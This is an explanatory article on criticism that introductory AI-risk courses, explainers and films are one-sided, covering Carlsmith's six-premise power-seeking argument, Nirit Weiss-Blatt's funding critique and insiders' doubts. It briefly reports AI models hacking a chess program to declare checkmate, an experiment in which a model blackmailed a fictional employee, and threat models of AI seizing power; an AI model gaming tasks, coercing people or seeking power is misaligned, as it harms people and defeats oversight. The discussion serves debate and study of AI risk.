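# Criticism that introductory AI risk materials are one-sided

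## What counts as an introduction to AI risk, and when is it one-sided?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since the 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence poses such a risk, and in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement calling its reduction a global priority. Other scientists and scholars think the argument is weak or wrong. Many people first encounter the argument in introductory material, meaning a course, explainer, FAQ, textbook, video or film made for newcomers. Most people who make this material already take the risk seriously. Critics, including the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, object that they tell newcomers only one side.

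### The kinds of material

In a cohort course, a small group reads set texts and discusses them at regular meetings with a facilitator. The largest current example is BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people across most mental work. The course is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. For each unit, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others in a two-hour video meeting. BlueDot Impact also offers a 90-minute course for complete beginners.

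The format grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, England, that discussed one AI safety paper or blog post at a time. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, offered to write a curriculum, and in early 2021 he and the researcher Evan Hubinger tested it on ten organisers of AI safety groups. EA Cambridge then ran it online. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and is a large source of money for AI safety. When Ngo (2021) invited people to the next round in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the most recent round had drawn around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Roughly the first half of his curriculum covered reasons to worry about AGI, and the rest covered mostly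 technical proposals for making it safe.

Jamie Bernardi, who had run the reading group, wrote for Johnian, a St John's College, Cambridge, publication, that he had meant to continue his own research alongside the courses, but demand for them grew too quickly. In August 2022 he and his colleagues founded BlueDot Impact with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. They called the courses AI Safety Fundamentals for some time afterwards. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports 400 participants in the first course under the new organisation and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026. Student groups also run the format. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with no work outside the weekly meeting.

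An explainer is a single article that presents the whole case. A current example is *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published in 2025 by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Zershaaneh's *New 80,000 Hours problem profile* calls it a "detailed, introductory resource" and says it replaces a 2022 article whose case was mostly theoretical. An FAQ splits the same material into short answers that readers can take in any order. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started the best-known one, and AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* reported 280 live answers for it at the time, with hundreds more in draft.

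One textbook is *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It has an accompanying free course. According to its web page, the 2024 course had nine weeks of reading and discussion, then four weeks for a personal project, which could be a critique of AI safety claims the participant disagreed with.

Videos reach far more people than any of these. 80,000 Hours runs the YouTube channel AI in Context, and its video team reported over 10 million views for the channel's first film and over 3 million for its second. A later film adapts *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and includes interviews with a sitting US congressman, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hold a range of views on the book. *The AI Doc*, a feature documentary made for cinemas, is from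 2026. Someone who doubts a step in a film's argument has to look for an answer alone, while someone in a cohort course can raise the doubt that same week with a facilitator and seven or eight other people.

### The standard argument in six steps

People make the case for existential risk from AI in several ways. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one version into six premises, adding that it was not the only version of the worry. His outline has since become common ground for both camps: 80,000 Hours drew on it for its explainer, and the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic, took it as his target in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In plain words, with labels close to Thorstad's, it runs:

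1. Possibility: people will be able, at a bearable cost, to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
2. Incentives: companies and governments will have strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: developers will find it much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
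4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems will in fact seek power over humans, with very large effects. Carlsmith suggested more than a trillion dollars of damage as a mark.
5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith set a date of 2070, mainly so that he and his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. He also made each premise conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the conclusion. A reader can therefore find every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, for example, would give the conclusion about 26 per cent. Carlsmith's own estimate was roughly 5 per cent in 2021 and more than 10 per cent a year later, and he included cautions about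 putting numbers on such a chain of premises.

Step 3 depends on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. 80,000 Hours describes two ways this happens. In specification gaming, a system follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. For example, when researchers told some models to win at chess, the models hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that works in training but fails in a new setting. One system was trained on a simple video race in which a coin always lay along the route. It learned to go for the coin, so when the coin was elsewhere, it left the route to chase it and sometimes lost the race.

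"Misalignment" covers a very wide range of cases. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned under the usual definitions. The argument requires misalignment bad enough that a system would accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of its goals, so showing that misalignment is common is not enough to show that step 3 leads to step 4.

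The link between those steps is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation, just as people driving to another city for different reasons all need fuel. Thorstad finds two claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement of the thesis. The first is that certain things would help an agent reach almost any goal, and the second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He adds a third claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe requires, that many agents would pursue those things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. As an example, he says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he cares about other things as well. Many introductions define instrumental convergence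 by the first claim, that power is useful, which few sceptics would dispute. Thorstad disagrees with supporters of the argument about the third claim.

The six steps do not cover every kind of AI risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a paper for a wide audience, sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs". Only the last corresponds to the argument above. In the third unit of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, participants choose from four threats: concentrated power, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Here, "sceptic" means anyone who rejects or strongly doubts the argument for existential risk from AI, whatever they think of its other harms. Someone who worries a good deal about pandemics made with AI's help but rejects step 4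 outright is therefore a sceptic.

### Omission, overconfidence and recruitment

People who call an introduction one-sided may mean any of three things.

Critics who allege omission say that the author leaves the sceptics out. They can check this against the reading list, the interviewees and the works cited, but some cases are borderline. For example, 80,000 Hours sets out ten objections in its explainer and replies to each, mostly in its own words. Critics could disagree about whether this counts as including the sceptics, since some might want the reader to hear from someone who holds the objection.

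Critics call an introduction overconfident when it states contested premises as facts. A premise is contested if informed people reject or doubt it for stated reasons. The evidence for this criticism is the introduction's wording and what its chosen texts assume. An early example came from inside the field in 2021, when Ngo posted his revised curriculum. A participant from the first round noticed that a reading on whether humans would build goal-directed systems at all had become optional, and that the remaining required texts for that week "essentially take for granted" that AGI would have large-scale goals. Before the course, this participant had never considered that AGI might lack such goals. Ngo agreed that the question was important and changed one of the readings to two sections of Carlsmith's report.

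Critics who call the material recruitment are saying that it exists to win people over to a belief, a movement or a career. The evidence for or against this is who paid for the material, what its makers count as success, and what they invite the reader to do next. Little of this need appear in the text itself.

The charges come apart easily. Suppose an explainer contained this invented paragraph:

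> Within a few decades companies will build AI systems that do almost any mental work better than a person. These systems will have goals of their own, and since power is useful for nearly every goal, they will try to take it from us. Some computer scientists disagree. They think AI will stay a tool under human control, with no goals of its own. Their best essay is the second reading below, and it is worth an hour of your time.

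The author gives the sceptics a fair sentence and a recommended reading, so has not left them out. But the author is overconfident, writing "will" about steps 1 and 4 where an informed opponent would write "might", and not mentioning step 3. If the author also edits a general encyclopaedia and does not care what readers do afterwards, the charge of recruitment fails too.

If every "will" in the first two sentences were changed to "might" and everything from "Some computer scientists" onwards were deleted, the author would no longer be overclaiming but would have left out the sceptics. If the paragraph kept both the "might" and the sceptics, but appeared on the site of an organisation that measures its success by how many readers change careers, only the recruitment charge would remain, and the paragraph itself would contain no evidence for it. These charges are separate, so an organisation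 that points to the sceptics on its reading list has replied only to the charge of omission.

### False balance

Giving sceptics more room does not always improve an introduction. It can create false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence favours one. A familiar example is a television debate between one climate scientist and one person who denies that humans are warming the planet, which leaves viewers thinking that researchers are evenly split.

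Whether giving AI sceptics equal time would be false balance depends on the evidence, and the two sides disagree about what the evidence shows. Carlsmith asked a selection of researchers to review his argument, and 80,000 Hours reports that their estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2070 ran from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. Because he chose the reviewers, the range cannot show how opinion is distributed among experts, but it does show that people who have examined the same argument can differ by a factor of millions. An author writing about AI risk therefore cannot appeal to a consensus as a climate scientist can. Equal time could also favour the other side, because if the sceptics are right, it makes the danger look better supported than it is.

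It probably makes more sense to judge balance one step at a time. An author might have good grounds for treating step 2 as close to settled, but not step 5. Giving both sides equal time on every step would then mislead the reader about step 2.

### Teaching, training and campaigning

How much balance an author owes readers also depends on what the text is for. Beginners have to trust their teacher because they cannot yet tell which claims experts dispute. That is a reason to hold teachers to a high standard. They should point out the contested steps in an argument and give the best case against them, without creating false balance.

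Training is for people who have already decided to work on a problem and want the skills to do it. A course for cancer nurses does not spend its first week on whether cancer is worth treating, and nobody calls it one-sided for that. BlueDot Impact describes *AGI Strategy* as a course for people "new to working on AI safety, not new to thinking hard", which makes it at least partly training. The comparison with nursing is clearly weak in one respect, because informed people doubt steps 3 to 5, whereas no informed group doubts that cancer kills people.

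Campaigners argue openly for a conclusion, so audiences expect one-sidedness and can discount for it. Campaigners are usually expected at least to say nothing false or misleading, but few people expect them to make their opponents' case as well. Barristers are held to a similar standard, but in court someone else argues the other side and a judge hears both, while a person watching a video at home may never hear the reply.

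Much introductory material does more than one of these jobs. Four of the five core claims in 80,000 Hours' explainer cover roughly the same ground as the six steps. The fifth, that work on the problem is neglected and tractable, is a reason to join in. 80,000 Hours calls its argument "strong but not decisive". AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* promises to "explain and build a case for" existential risk, which combines teaching and advocacy, though a development copy of the site describes AISafety.info's goal as informing people about extinction risk without advocating any particular policy. Readerships also change. The Cambridge curriculum began as an entry point to a reading group for people already interested in AI safety, but before the end of 2021 Ngo was taking applications from anyone.

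## What do Nirit Weiss-Blatt and other outside critics charge?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt studies how the press covers technology. Her 2021 book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, traced how coverage of Silicon Valley shifted from admiration towards hostility, and how the companies defended themselves. In 2023 she began writing about AI for the website Techdirt and in her own newsletter, *AI Panic*. Her *Publications* list also includes *The AI Technopanic and its Effects*, a May 2024 report she wrote with Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley for the Abundance Institute, a think tank in Utah.

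Weiss-Blatt mostly does not address the six-step argument. In her Freethink essay *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, drawn from a forthcoming book, she calls scenarios like Eliezer Yudkowsky's "riddled with holes" but does not list the holes, and adds that by now the validity of the claims "hardly matters". She asks who tells the story, who pays for it and why journalists repeat it.

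### Donors, test messages and headlines

In her account, a few rich donors pay for most of the warnings. She repeatedly names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving; Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud. In her Freethink essay, she holds them responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI.

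Some of those organisations depend on one donor for most of their money. In *2023*, her review of that year for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt reported that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 per cent of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. She put Elon Musk's share of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, at nearly 90 per cent. That figure matches FLI's budget for 2021, when, according to Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Musk's foundation gave 3.5 million of 4 million euros. But in the same year the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency that it turned into $665 million, so most of its money comes from Buterin, not Musk. Weiss-Blatt later reported the gift herself.

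The Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory survey the public to find the most persuasive account of extinction, according to Ben's Bites, a newsletter that summarised Nirit Weiss-Blatt's articles on the subject. The newsletter said the groups found that different phrases worked on Republicans and Democrats. Weiss-Blatt says they want to create a sense of urgency and so win strict regulation.

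*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter to readers of the AI newsletter The Batch, credits Weiss-Blatt's blog and makes a narrower version of the same complaint. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, while disagreeing deeply with them, and objects to organisations that search for whatever message will turn the public against AI. This narrower complaint is easier to defend. Health authorities test their wording too, so testing doesn't show that a warning is false or that the people giving it are insincere. But it does mean the public hears the version that moved people most in a survey, which may not be the most accurate one.

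Weiss-Blatt criticises journalists for printing warnings about AI without saying who is behind them. She asks them to report who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work, but she does not ask them to denounce every claim. As evidence that alarm dominates, she cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13 per cent concerned positive uses of AI.

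The wider research is more mixed. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews studies of AI coverage, most of which predate the generative AI boom. One study of Britain, China and India found that coverage tended to reflect each country's priorities, hopes and fears. Early British headlines about generative AI swung between promise and imminent danger, a pattern the review calls "perhaps closer to the concerns highlighted by Weiss-Blatt".

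Her own interviews also suggest a cause unrelated to donors. Steve Rose of The Guardian reported that his article on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as his article on its best cases, and Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker told her that people pay more attention to negative things. Editors would therefore have a reason to print predictions of extinction even if nobody funded the people making them. Donors probably have more influence on who is available for interview, since someone with a salary and a press office is easier to quote than someone who writes about AI at weekends.

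### What the funding totals count

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly drew on Weiss-Blatt's work, and Open Philanthropy replied. Her published totals measure different things, so readers need to know what each one counts. The first comes from her review of 2023, the next two from a post on X preserved in *Test Information Space*, a page of bookmarks, and the latest from Techdirt's *2024*, her review of that year.

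| When | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $500 million | Funding since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy, for reducing existential and similar risks from advanced AI. Excludes work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation |
| Undated post | $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion | Two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, each with FLI's $665 million added |
| December 2024 | $1.6 billion | Includes about $780 million from Open Philanthropy and FLI's $665 million |

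She took the first total from public grant databases and the organisations' own websites, so others can check it. More than half of the rise from $500 million to $1.6 billion in a year comes from FLI's gift, which dates from 2021 and was left out of the first total, so the rise does not mean that spending tripled. The gift makes up about 42 per cent of the latest total. It also differs in kind from the rest, because it is money one organisation received, whether or not it has been spent, while Open Philanthropy's $780 million is money a foundation gave to many organisations.

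Open Philanthropy's share is the sum of three grant categories: potential risks from advanced AI, global catastrophic risks, and "capacity building" for global catastrophic risks. Weiss-Blatt treats all three as funding for the same network. That may be right for many of the grants, but global catastrophic risks also include pandemics, so some of the money probably has little to do with AI.

In her Freethink essay, Weiss-Blatt lists think tanks, research grants and scholarships among the things the money buys, so these totals are not publicity budgets. The sums for introductory material are much smaller. She reports $7,533,224 from Open Philanthropy for Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel about science, and $4,265,355 for Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers. Together they come to under $12 million, about 1.5 per cent of the $780 million, and Kurzgesagt covers many subjects besides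 AI. Still, $4 million is a lot for one YouTube channel. Rational Animations also told its funder that an educational video works better when viewers can easily fall into an "intellectual rabbit hole" afterwards, which supports her view that these videos serve a purpose beyond teaching.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom she quotes, argued that the half-billion could have saved 100,000 lives if it had been spent on malaria. This is a fair challenge to a movement that claims to do the most good, but it works only if the danger is very small. With about eight billion people alive, the spending would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 80,000. Pinker thinks it did not, but to show that he would have to argue about the risk itself.

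### What a shared funder can and cannot show

A newcomer who hears the same warning from a textbook, a YouTube channel and a policy institute might assume that the three reached it independently. If one foundation chose all three partly because they shared its view, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Weiss-Blatt's research is most useful for revealing such connections, which matter especially in introductory material because a beginner has no other way of knowing about them.

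The imbalance would exist even without rich donors. People who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to found an organisation about it, while most people who think the idea is silly go back to their other work. Donations make the imbalance larger by letting believers stay in the field full time.

None of this shows whether the warnings are true. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, well before the large grants, which Weiss-Blatt counts from 2014. Donors may fund a cause because its arguments convinced them. Joe Carlsmith wrote his six-premise report while working at Open Philanthropy, so a reader can reasonably ask whether he would have been as free to publish a report that found no risk worth worrying about. But whether a deployed system would seek power over people does not depend on who employed Carlsmith, and Thorstad, who rejects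 his argument, had to find fault with its premises.

A Philadelphia Inquirer report (2026) on groups that recruit online creators to warn about AI risk also describes political funds on the opposing side, tied to Meta and OpenAI. Weiss-Blatt has written for the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies. A funder's interest in a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't refute the claim, whether it is Weiss-Blatt's or Yudkowsky's.

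Her vocabulary makes that harder. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook* she defines an "AI doomer" as someone who meets every criterion on a list. The criteria include making up fake scenarios and not bothering with evidence for them, so no one with good evidence can count as a doomer. She tells Techdirt's readers that Yudkowsky meets every criterion, but she doesn't establish whether his scenarios lack evidence. She has since come closer to addressing the arguments. According to Reletter's listing of her newsletter, *AI PANIC*, a spring 2026 issue discusses a study of the unstated assumptions in 81 papers on existential risk from AI.

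### The review of *The AI Doc*

Weiss-Blatt's most detailed criticism of a work for newcomers is *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), her review of the film *The AI Doc*, written within a week of its cinema release in March 2026. In the film, Daniel Roher, one of its two directors, is about to become a father and asks people in and around AI what sort of world his child will live in.

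Roher interviewed a wide range of people, including some who disagree with Yudkowsky, so a charge that he left them all out would be hard to support. Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks and Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, warn of catastrophe. Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon are enthusiastic about AI. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and Karen Hao criticise what AI companies are already doing. Roher also interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

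Weiss-Blatt accuses him of false balance instead. For example, she objects that he sets the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she calls "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". She also says that he opens with the worst predictions and presents the people who made them as more moderate than they are.

She also complains that he does not challenge his interviewees. Viewers do not learn, for example, that Yudkowsky has said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, or that Leahy has called for a 20-year pause. Her strongest example is Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. The film presents Harris as between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, and it ends with his call to action and a code for viewers to scan. His organisation had received $500,000 from FLI, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with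 existential risk. That grant is relevant to whether Harris is in the middle.

She also lists three statements that she calls false or misleading. One is the film's account of an experiment in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee. The other two have little to do with whether AI could cause human extinction:

- Leahy says there is more regulation on selling a sandwich to the public than on developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and many other laws already apply to AI. She is right that AI companies do not operate outside the law. But most of the laws she lists govern what a company does with its product or its customers, and Leahy was talking about development. In Europe his slogan is harder to defend, since the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI, as Weiss-Blatt complains elsewhere.
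- Hao says that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt answers that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. She adds that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. These are good reasons to distrust the general alarm, though a county's average cannot rule out a shortage in one town.

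Weiss-Blatt's two main complaints are that the film treats unequal views as equal and that it gives "disproportionate authority" to the pessimists. These are consistent if the evidence strongly favours the sceptics. If it favoured them nine to one, an even split would give the pessimists five times their due. Faulting the director for asking soft questions is consistent with both complaints, because he could have given Yudkowsky less time and still questioned him harder.

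The false balance complaint therefore depends on her premise that the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side, which she supports in the review mainly by comparing credentials. The result of that comparison depends on whom she picks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Comparing Hinton's credentials with Li's would not have shown which side was right.

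This complaint also fits badly with the advice Weiss-Blatt gave journalists in 2022, which was to beware of both overconfident technologists and critics, and to provide evidence and "diverse perspectives to balance their quotes". Roher provided diverse perspectives by putting Li and Yudkowsky in the same film but, if Weiss-Blatt describes it accurately, he mostly failed to provide evidence.

The complaint about soft questions is stronger, because a viewer can accept it without deciding whether AI is dangerous. It also applies to the questions put to AI enthusiasts. One reviewer Weiss-Blatt quotes thought that Roher gave both camps so much time, with so little pushback, that the first half felt like an advertisement for the technology.

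### Newcomers to effective altruism

In an April 2024 article, Weiss-Blatt accused effective altruism of a bait-and-switch in which its leaders attracted people with charity for the world's poor and then moved them towards AI risk. She drew on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes the movement's public face from its inner core, and on many forum posts, mostly from 2011 to 2020.

Some of the posts are damaging. In 2011 one influential member told a high-school student that a career organisation, the forerunner of 80,000 Hours, was right to talk about "lives saved" in public and about existential risk with committed members. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported AI safety charities, wrote that people like him should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism published a model of its work as a funnel and wrote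 that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone one step along.

Other posts are weaker evidence. In 2012 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, observed that new members tended to start with poverty or animals and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. He was describing people changing their minds, and the same pattern would appear if nobody had planned it. A 2019 guide that she quotes told organisers to mention a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled, which suggests that some members saw the problem and wanted to fix it. These posts do not establish her conclusion that the founders planned from day one to mislead donors and new members.

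This is a serious charge against introductions to effective altruism, but it is nearly the opposite of the usual charge against introductions to AI risk. The people she quotes wanted to keep AI risk out of sight, while a course called *AGI Strategy* has its subject in its title. In a note to her review of 2024, she also calls recruitment at elite universities a bait-and-switch, again without naming a course.

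Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt and Freethink articles cover films, campaigns, surveys, lobbying and funding. None of them examines an AI risk course or its reading list, and none of the newsletter titles she lists through 2024 mentions one. People who cite her against BlueDot Impact or a university reading group are therefore extending her argument.

### Extinction talk and present harms

Other critics object to the subject of the warnings. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American in 2023 that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrests, wider surveillance and deepfake pornography. They also think it flatters AI companies by implying that their products are very capable. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues had made a similar case that March in reply to FLI's call for a pause.

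AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* compares the heads of the large AI firms with those of tobacco companies. The article raises the possibility of a secret agreement among them in 2023, but considers it more likely that each saw how powerful the story of existential risk was and promoted it. It also suggests that politicians and journalists probably found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias.

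Weiss-Blatt agreed with part of this in April 2023. Reviewing *The AI Dilemma*, a recorded talk by Harris and Aza Raskin, she wrote that its sensationalism distracts from deepfakes, bias, security risks and AI companies' lack of transparency. She also disputed a survey of AI researchers that the speakers cited. But she disagrees with the present-harms critics on other points. They mostly want governments to hold AI companies to account now, while she spends much of her effort opposing strict rules. One of the three statements she attacks in *The AI Doc* is Hao's warning about water.

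The claim that worry about AI catastrophe crowds out worry about immediate harms looks wrong for individual readers, at least in the short run. In three experiments published in 2025 with 10,800 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Those about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

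The critics could still be right about journalists and politicians, the people AlgorithmWatch had in mind, because space on a newspaper's front page and time in a parliamentary committee are more limited than a reader's attention. Course time is also limited, and the four threats that participants in *AGI Strategy* choose from do not include wrongful arrests.

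## What do people inside the field criticise?

Critics inside the field mostly think the risk is real. They question whether newcomers understand the argument they come to believe, whereas Weiss-Blatt asks who funds warnings about AI. This matters to the insiders because someone who joins the field because of a bad argument may spend years on useless research.

### How a reading group can teach a bad argument

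In 2022 and 2023, a growing number of student clubs, retreats and workshops introduced people to existential risk from AI. This was part of field-building, the work of increasing the number of people and organisations in AI safety. One member of the movement argued in 2023 that field-building gives organisers a reason to neglect the quality of their arguments, because they want newcomers to start contributing. Many organisers are not AI experts, and some joined because they believed the problem was important, without ever having faced a good counterargument.

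An organiser may pick an argument because it persuades people, even if an expert would see a flaw in it. For example, some tell newcomers that AI systems will inevitably seek power because they maximise reward. Reward is a score that developers use in training to strengthen certain behaviour. It doesn't obviously follow that the trained system will aim for a high score, and researchers dispute the point. Organisers may also leave out opposing arguments, or cite the share of researchers who see a chance of catastrophe without saying how widely researchers disagree.

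*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But the experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. So most of those who agreed did not know the name of the idea that links steps 3 and 4 of the standard argument. An organiser who quoted only the 78 per cent would be accurate, but would make it sound as if those experts had endorsed that argument.

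The 2023 critic also worried that participants in the meetings may go along with the readings or the facilitator because belief in AI risk seems to be the right answer. Some skim the texts, notice they are confused, and still leave believing the conclusion.

The same critic gave reasons not to worry too much. People might do useful work without being able to defend the whole case, and newcomers who examine every step might end up confused and do nothing. Organisers might have better uses for their time, or their standards might already be good enough. Since researchers disagree about so much, what looks like bad reasoning may come from different starting assumptions. The point about useful work seems right for an engineer who tests models but wrong for someone choosing what to research, because that choice depends on which steps of the argument she believes. The critic did not measure how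 often any of these problems occur.

### A data scientist who could not form a view

In 2022, a data scientist in Finland described how she had tried for years to form an opinion on AI risk and failed. She had a master's degree in data science and helped run the country's effective altruism group. In 2019 a fellow member recommended some research papers and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which made the classic case for the danger. One paper looked to her like a list of ordinary good practice in machine learning, and she gave up on the book. For a while she told people she didn't know enough to have a view. Later she decided she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway.

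After finishing *Superintelligence* in 2021, she took AI risk less seriously. Some passages struck her as too strange, including one about approximating the values of AI systems built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse. She much preferred *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who connected the risk to existing systems and explained what they still lacked. It convinced her that people could study the subject sensibly, but she still saw little connection between the danger and any method she knew.

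Then she took the Cambridge course. She asked for a group that included someone from industry and didn't get one. The readings seemed to her either trivially true or irrelevant. As the weeks passed she talked more, but she was acting the part of someone who knew the slang and made the right references, and after each meeting she was relieved that nobody had noticed. Her facilitator probably thought a quiet participant was gaining confidence.

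Enthusiasts often answered her questions by sending a link. If she had already read it, some gave up and told her it was fine to disagree. She felt they were deciding whether she was worth persuading, though she thought this was probably unfair to most of them. When she asked friends what they had read before they were convinced, they usually said they had always thought AI was important. She also found three people on the course who had worked in machine learning before they took up AI safety, and all three named *Superintelligence*.

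She was reluctant to make up her mind partly because she thought she might have to leave a movement she liked if she decided that AI risk was unimportant. When she finally asked her friends, they told her they would still want her in the group.

Her account shows how a participant can appear to agree without being persuaded, but she did learn from what she read. Her university's most popular online course, also an introduction, was one-sided in the sceptics' favour. It taught that a superintelligent system would be clever enough to know that someone who asks for paper clips doesn't want the Earth turned into a paper clip factory. She could now explain that this isn't reassuring, because a system can know what people want without caring about it.

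Richard Ngo, who designed the Cambridge curriculum, replied that he had often been frustrated by how badly the field explained the problem, and that he found neither book very persuasive. He guessed that she remained unconvinced partly because her standards were unusually high. She had also complained that his curriculum described a system as deceiving its human evaluators when they had simply misjudged its behaviour. Ngo rewrote the passage to say that the behaviour misled them.

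### Doubters within effective altruism

Others in the movement also had doubts. Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, interviewed 22 effective altruists who either thought that general AI could not plausibly cause extinction or thought the movement overrated the problem. He had advertised for such people on Reddit, Slack and Facebook, so his interviews cannot show how common they were. They knew something about the subject. Half had spent between 10 and 50 hours on it, a range that includes the 25 hours of *AGI Strategy*, and 40 per cent had spent 100 hours or more. Nearly half used AI or machine learning at least a little in their jobs.

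Many of their reasons were objections to step 1, the claim that people will be able to build such systems:

- Forecasters had been wrong about AI before, and progress looked slow.
- Machine learning finds statistical patterns, and general intelligence needs some further ingredient that nobody has identified.
- An AI system could not rapidly improve itself, because nothing in its training would teach it to.

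Others doubted that a capable system could take over. Some expected people to keep checking its proposals before acting on them. Some thought that it would need money, chips, electricity and human helpers, and that somebody would notice it acquiring them. One said that humans are powerful because millions of them cooperate, so they would still outmatch a single very intelligent machine.

Trötzmüller did not count how often each reason came up, so the most common one is unknown. Some of the reasons are now outdated. For example, one interviewee said that a computer would not answer a complex or nuanced question, which chatbots now routinely do. The objections about oversight and resources still need an answer, because they don't depend on how capable AI systems were in 2022.

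He thought some of the arguments were well reasoned and others had convincing rebuttals his interviewees had never come across. His own view barely changed, and he concluded that the movement needed to explain AI safety better. That may be true for the people who had missed a rebuttal, but better communication is the right remedy only if the doubters are wrong. The same interviews could also have been used to look for mistakes in the case for AI risk.

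### Garfinkel and the classic arguments

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. One reason was that the classic arguments assume a sudden jump to very powerful AI. If systems become more general gradually, people have more warning and more time to prepare. He still thought AI safety was a high priority. His complaint, as 80,000 Hours summarised it, was that the arguments had received too little scrutiny given the millions of dollars and the many career changes based on them.

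In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said he felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he was not sure what. He recalled that many effective altruists concerned with the long-term future had once thought AGI would probably come soon and suddenly, and had found all the existing criticisms weak. He argued that new evidence could not fully explain why their views had since softened, because people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier, and a few had. He blamed too much deference, among other things, and thought that members had underestimated how uncertain and how optimistic the movement's prominent figures were.

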